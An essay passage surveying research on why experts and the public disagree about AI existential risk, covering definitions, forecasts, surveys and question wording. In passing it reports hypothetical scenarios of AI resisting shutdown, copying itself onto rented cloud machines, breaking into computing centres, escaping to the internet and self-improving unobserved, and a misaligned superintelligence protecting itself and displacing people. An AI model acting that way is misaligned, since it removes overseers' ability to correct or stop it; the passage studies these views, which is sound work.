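| Definitional | What a term means or covers | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Definitions caused slightly less disagreement than their share of the premises would suggest, though the difference could be chance. Forecasts caused more than twice as much. The method can detect disputes about definitions when people have them openly. In the podcast's debate about AI companions, where guests disagree about what counts as a real relationship, definitions made up about 10% of the roots of disagreement. That figure is much less certain because it comes from only 255 pairs.

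One pair is Yann LeCun, who thinks gradual development will keep the risks manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. According to the models' analysis, their disagreement stems from three questions, none of which is about what "superintelligence" means: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies when there is no second chance.

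LeCun also argued that AI, unlike social animals, would have no built-in desire to dominate. This doesn't appear among the disagreements, presumably because the Yampolskiy argument that the models compared it with doesn't mention motivation. The method finds a disagreement only where both speakers have taken a position, so it can miss a difference over what an AI would want if only one of them discusses it.

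### Definitions inside causal claims

Guests left 39.7% of their definitional premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. The models filled in missing premises on the assumption that each speaker's argument was coherent, so the 4% figure already includes some unstated definitions. But if one guest uses "control" to mean being able to switch a system off, and another uses it to mean being able to foresee everything the system does, a model might supply a sensible premise for each argument without detecting the difference.

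The instructions for sorting premises make this more likely. A causal premise has the form "X leads to Y", and a definitional one "X is defined as Y". People seldom announce a definition in conversation, so someone who says that real intelligence leads to wisdom may be describing a process or may be refusing to call anything unwise intelligent.

The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, argued that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable and therefore speculation rather than science. Yudkowsky described how an AI might find security flaws, reach the internet and improve itself unobserved. In the models' analysis, the two men disagreed about what counts as science because they disagreed about a factual question, whether such arguments have testable content. They may also have disagreed about that question because they had different standards for calling something testable.

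Koçak and colleagues also catalogued the causal stories on each side and sorted them by hand under five questions. One question is whether people can engineer an AI's motivation, alignment and control. It covers 29 optimistic arguments and 35 pessimistic ones, including these:

| Side | Causal story | Arguments | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | AI did not evolve, so it has no drive to dominate or survive | 6 | 5 |
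| Optimistic | A genuinely intelligent system weighs many goals, so it would not pursue one to catastrophe | 4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | Intelligence and autonomy are separable, so people can keep a very intelligent AI under control | 3 | 3 |
| Pessimistic | A misaligned superintelligence would protect itself, gather resources and displace people | 14 | 12 |
| Pessimistic | A superintelligence may be too unlike a human mind for people to predict | 5 | 4 |
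| Pessimistic | Whether an AI seeks to preserve itself depends on how people design it | 1 | 1 |

The story about genuine intelligence is the clearest case of a causal claim that contains a definition. Both sides could agree to call a system "intelligent" only if it weighs many goals, and to call a system that plans brilliantly for a single goal an "optimiser". If the optimist then accepts that someone could build a dangerous optimiser, the dispute was about the word "intelligent". If she still says that nobody could, because brilliant planning requires weighing many goals, she is making a causal claim that experiments might test. Müller and Cannon's general and foot soldier also raise the question of whether the dispute is about a word or a causal claim.

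The disagreement about evolution depends less on definitions. Both the optimists and the pessimist who argues about self-preservation accept that a designed mind need not have evolved instincts. The optimists conclude that AI will have no motive to threaten anyone, while the pessimist concludes that designers could get its motives wrong. They can agree on what a drive is and still disagree about how reliably people can design an AI without one.

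In answer to another question, eight guests made the related argument that AI systems are tools without independent will or agency, and that the danger comes from people who misuse them. "Independent will" is as ambiguous as "rejecting its programming". Of its possible meanings, only a tendency to act against instructions is relevant to whether misuse is the only danger.

Because the definitional share is only 4%, even modest misclassification would matter. If one in ten of the causal roots were really about definitions, that share would double to 8%. When the models identified the same conflict, they agreed on its type about 85% of the time. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. However, they compared the arguments with the models' summaries rather than the original conversations, and they did not check how the models had classified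 the disagreements. Still, even if a quarter of the causal roots were really definitional, definitions would account for about 14% of all roots, well behind both causes and forecasts.

The evidence also comes from one podcast, whose host chose the guests. The 7,526 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, each of which appears in many pairs. Most of the guests were never in a room together. Koçak and colleagues accept that in a real exchange, clarification might remove some disagreements and expose others.

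### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven were sceptical about AI risk. Nine of these were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, and two were experts in the field. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, many of them known to the project's funder. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

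The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this drop had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

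The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, which is good evidence that their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. They differed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

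These differences are mainly about causes and forecasts, and Koçak and colleagues say the project supports their own result. But they also say both studies found differences in "underlying conceptualizations of intelligence and control", which are hard to separate from differences in definitions.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether the evaluators now called METR would find that an AI could operate on its own and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow a typical pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. But "avoid shutdown" can be defined in different ways. An AI could rent ordinary cloud computers for spare copies of itself, or it could break into secure computing centres, which would be much harder.

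The two groups were far closer on the probability of a wider range of serious harms from AI over the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%, which is a third higher. For catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was about 167 times the sceptics'. So the sceptics did not think AI was harmless, and many of them found even their own low estimates for 2100 worrying.

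Not all of this can be attributed to the time horizon, because the list of outcomes changed too. The organisers defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The broader question used a longer list, which included the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Someone who expected AI to take power this century and leave most people alive but miserable would count as a sceptic on the question about 2100 but not on the broader one. Part of the apparent disagreement about "AI risk" may therefore depend on which risks the term covers.

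An earlier, larger tournament run by the same institute had a similar result. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by then, so they disagreed mainly about what it would do.

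### A tool or an agent?

The question of what AI is like comes up more directly in a survey by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He sent it to 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They could agree or disagree with nine statements, including these:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
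| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

Respondents who thought that AIs would be tools were more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that people could always switch AIs off. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool" and contrasts it with the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". He concludes that some disagreements about safety come from different conceptions of AI.

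All the respondents used the same definition of AGI, as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. They still disagreed, which suggests that agreeing on a definition of capability would not settle much. But the survey did not define "their own goals or drives", so two experts could give opposite answers while predicting the same behaviour. For example, both might expect an AI to resist being switched off because it hasn't finished a task someone gave it. One might call it a tool because the goal came from a person, while the other might say that it has a drive to preserve itself.

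Field prefers another explanation, that many sceptics don't know the research. Only 21% of his respondents said they were at least fairly familiar with instrumental convergence. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through a safety fellowship. Respondents' views hardly changed after they read a short passage about AI risk.

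### The wording of the question

Small changes in how a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of risk. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second, though the definition of extinction was the same. A very large gap between two people's estimates therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they expect different things.

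Other differences in wording do affect what people are forecasting. The research group AI Impacts found that experts gave different answers about when AI would be able to do every task and when it would be able to do every occupation. This surprised the researchers, because an occupation seems to be just a set of tasks. But a respondent might think a nurse's job includes trust and responsibility that wouldn't appear on any list of tasks.

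In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The survey asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario. The institute at first reported the answers as probabilities, but later corrected its report. The two can differ widely, because an expert who saw a 51% chance of progress so rapid that everyone would recognise it might reasonably predict that 100% of the panel would choose "rapid".

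Wording doesn't always make a difference. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI with subjective experience would exist. Some gave a probability for each of several dates, and others gave a date for each of several probabilities. The raw answers looked different. Researchers asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 70% by 2100, while those asked for dates expected the chance to reach 90% by then. But after Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, the median forecasts from the two versions did not differ significantly.

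### What the public sees in machines

Some people outside the field already think AI can feel. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) presented the first nationally representative survey data on the subject, from American adults. A later round of the survey, in late 2024, found that 17% thought sentient AI existed, 45% thought it did not and 38% were not sure. In the same round, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, and two-thirds supported a ban on developing it.

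*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared these results with those from Prolific, a popular online recruitment service, where only 11% thought sentient AI existed and 57% supported a ban. Much research on how people see machine minds uses Prolific, so that research may understate how readily the public sees feelings in AI.

People generally find it easier to credit AI with agency than with experience, according to a review of earlier work in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025). In one study, participants compared eight products, including the voice assistant Siri and the vacuum cleaner Roomba, with living things. They rated every product as having more agency than a human foetus but less than a frog.

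The public also connects feeling with ability. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to match people as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most AI researchers did not think so for any of the abilities on the list. When a researcher says that a superintelligence would outdo humans at nearly everything, some listeners may therefore assume it would have to feel something. This could affect how dangerous they think it is, since 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers agreed that AI with subjective experience is more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

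Surveys give less direct evidence about free will. Dreksler and colleagues found that strong majorities in both groups favored holding an AI accountable for its actions if it had subjective experience, but respondents gave some of their lowest support to granting such an AI autonomy.

### Values in the definition

Some critics object to the concept of human-level or superhuman intelligence itself. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, like health, because calling something intelligent both describes it and approves of it. Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having, and may present that decision as a technical one.

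OpenAI has defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Unpaid care for an elderly parent would count for little under that definition. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their levels of AGI, although these are no harder to test than mental ones. By contrast, a test suggested by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. An AI that was superb at law and finance but couldn't make coffee in an unfamiliar home might meet OpenAI's definition and fail Wozniak's test. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also depends on which tasks count, because someone has to decide which domains are "of interest".

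Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to state the values in their definitions openly rather than remove them, and to give more of the public a say in those values. They warn that if large corporations alone promote a vision of AGI, whose values win will depend on power. The podcast guests made harsher versions of this complaint. Four argued that fear of AI doom gets in the way of progress, encourages harmful regulation or distracts from present problems, and one attributed the fear to clever men worrying about their status.

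An idea can serve someone's interests and still be true. A company might want to impress investors by exaggerating how powerful future AI will be, or to avoid regulation by playing down the danger, so its interests are a poor guide to the truth. It is also possible to describe the main risk without a general concept of intelligence, as Carlsmith does in his argument about power-seeking. A system that was only very good at hacking could empty a bank's accounts, and the loss would be the same whether or not anyone thought hacking was a worthwhile ability.

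The critics have a stronger case when a definition determines what people will build, fund or forbid. A ban on systems that beat humans at "essentially all cognitive tasks" might not cover an AI that ran every warehouse and weapons factory but wrote poetry worse than people do. Whoever chose the list of tasks would also be choosing whose products the ban applied to, and a company that helped draft the list would have an obvious interest in including tasks its own systems do badly.
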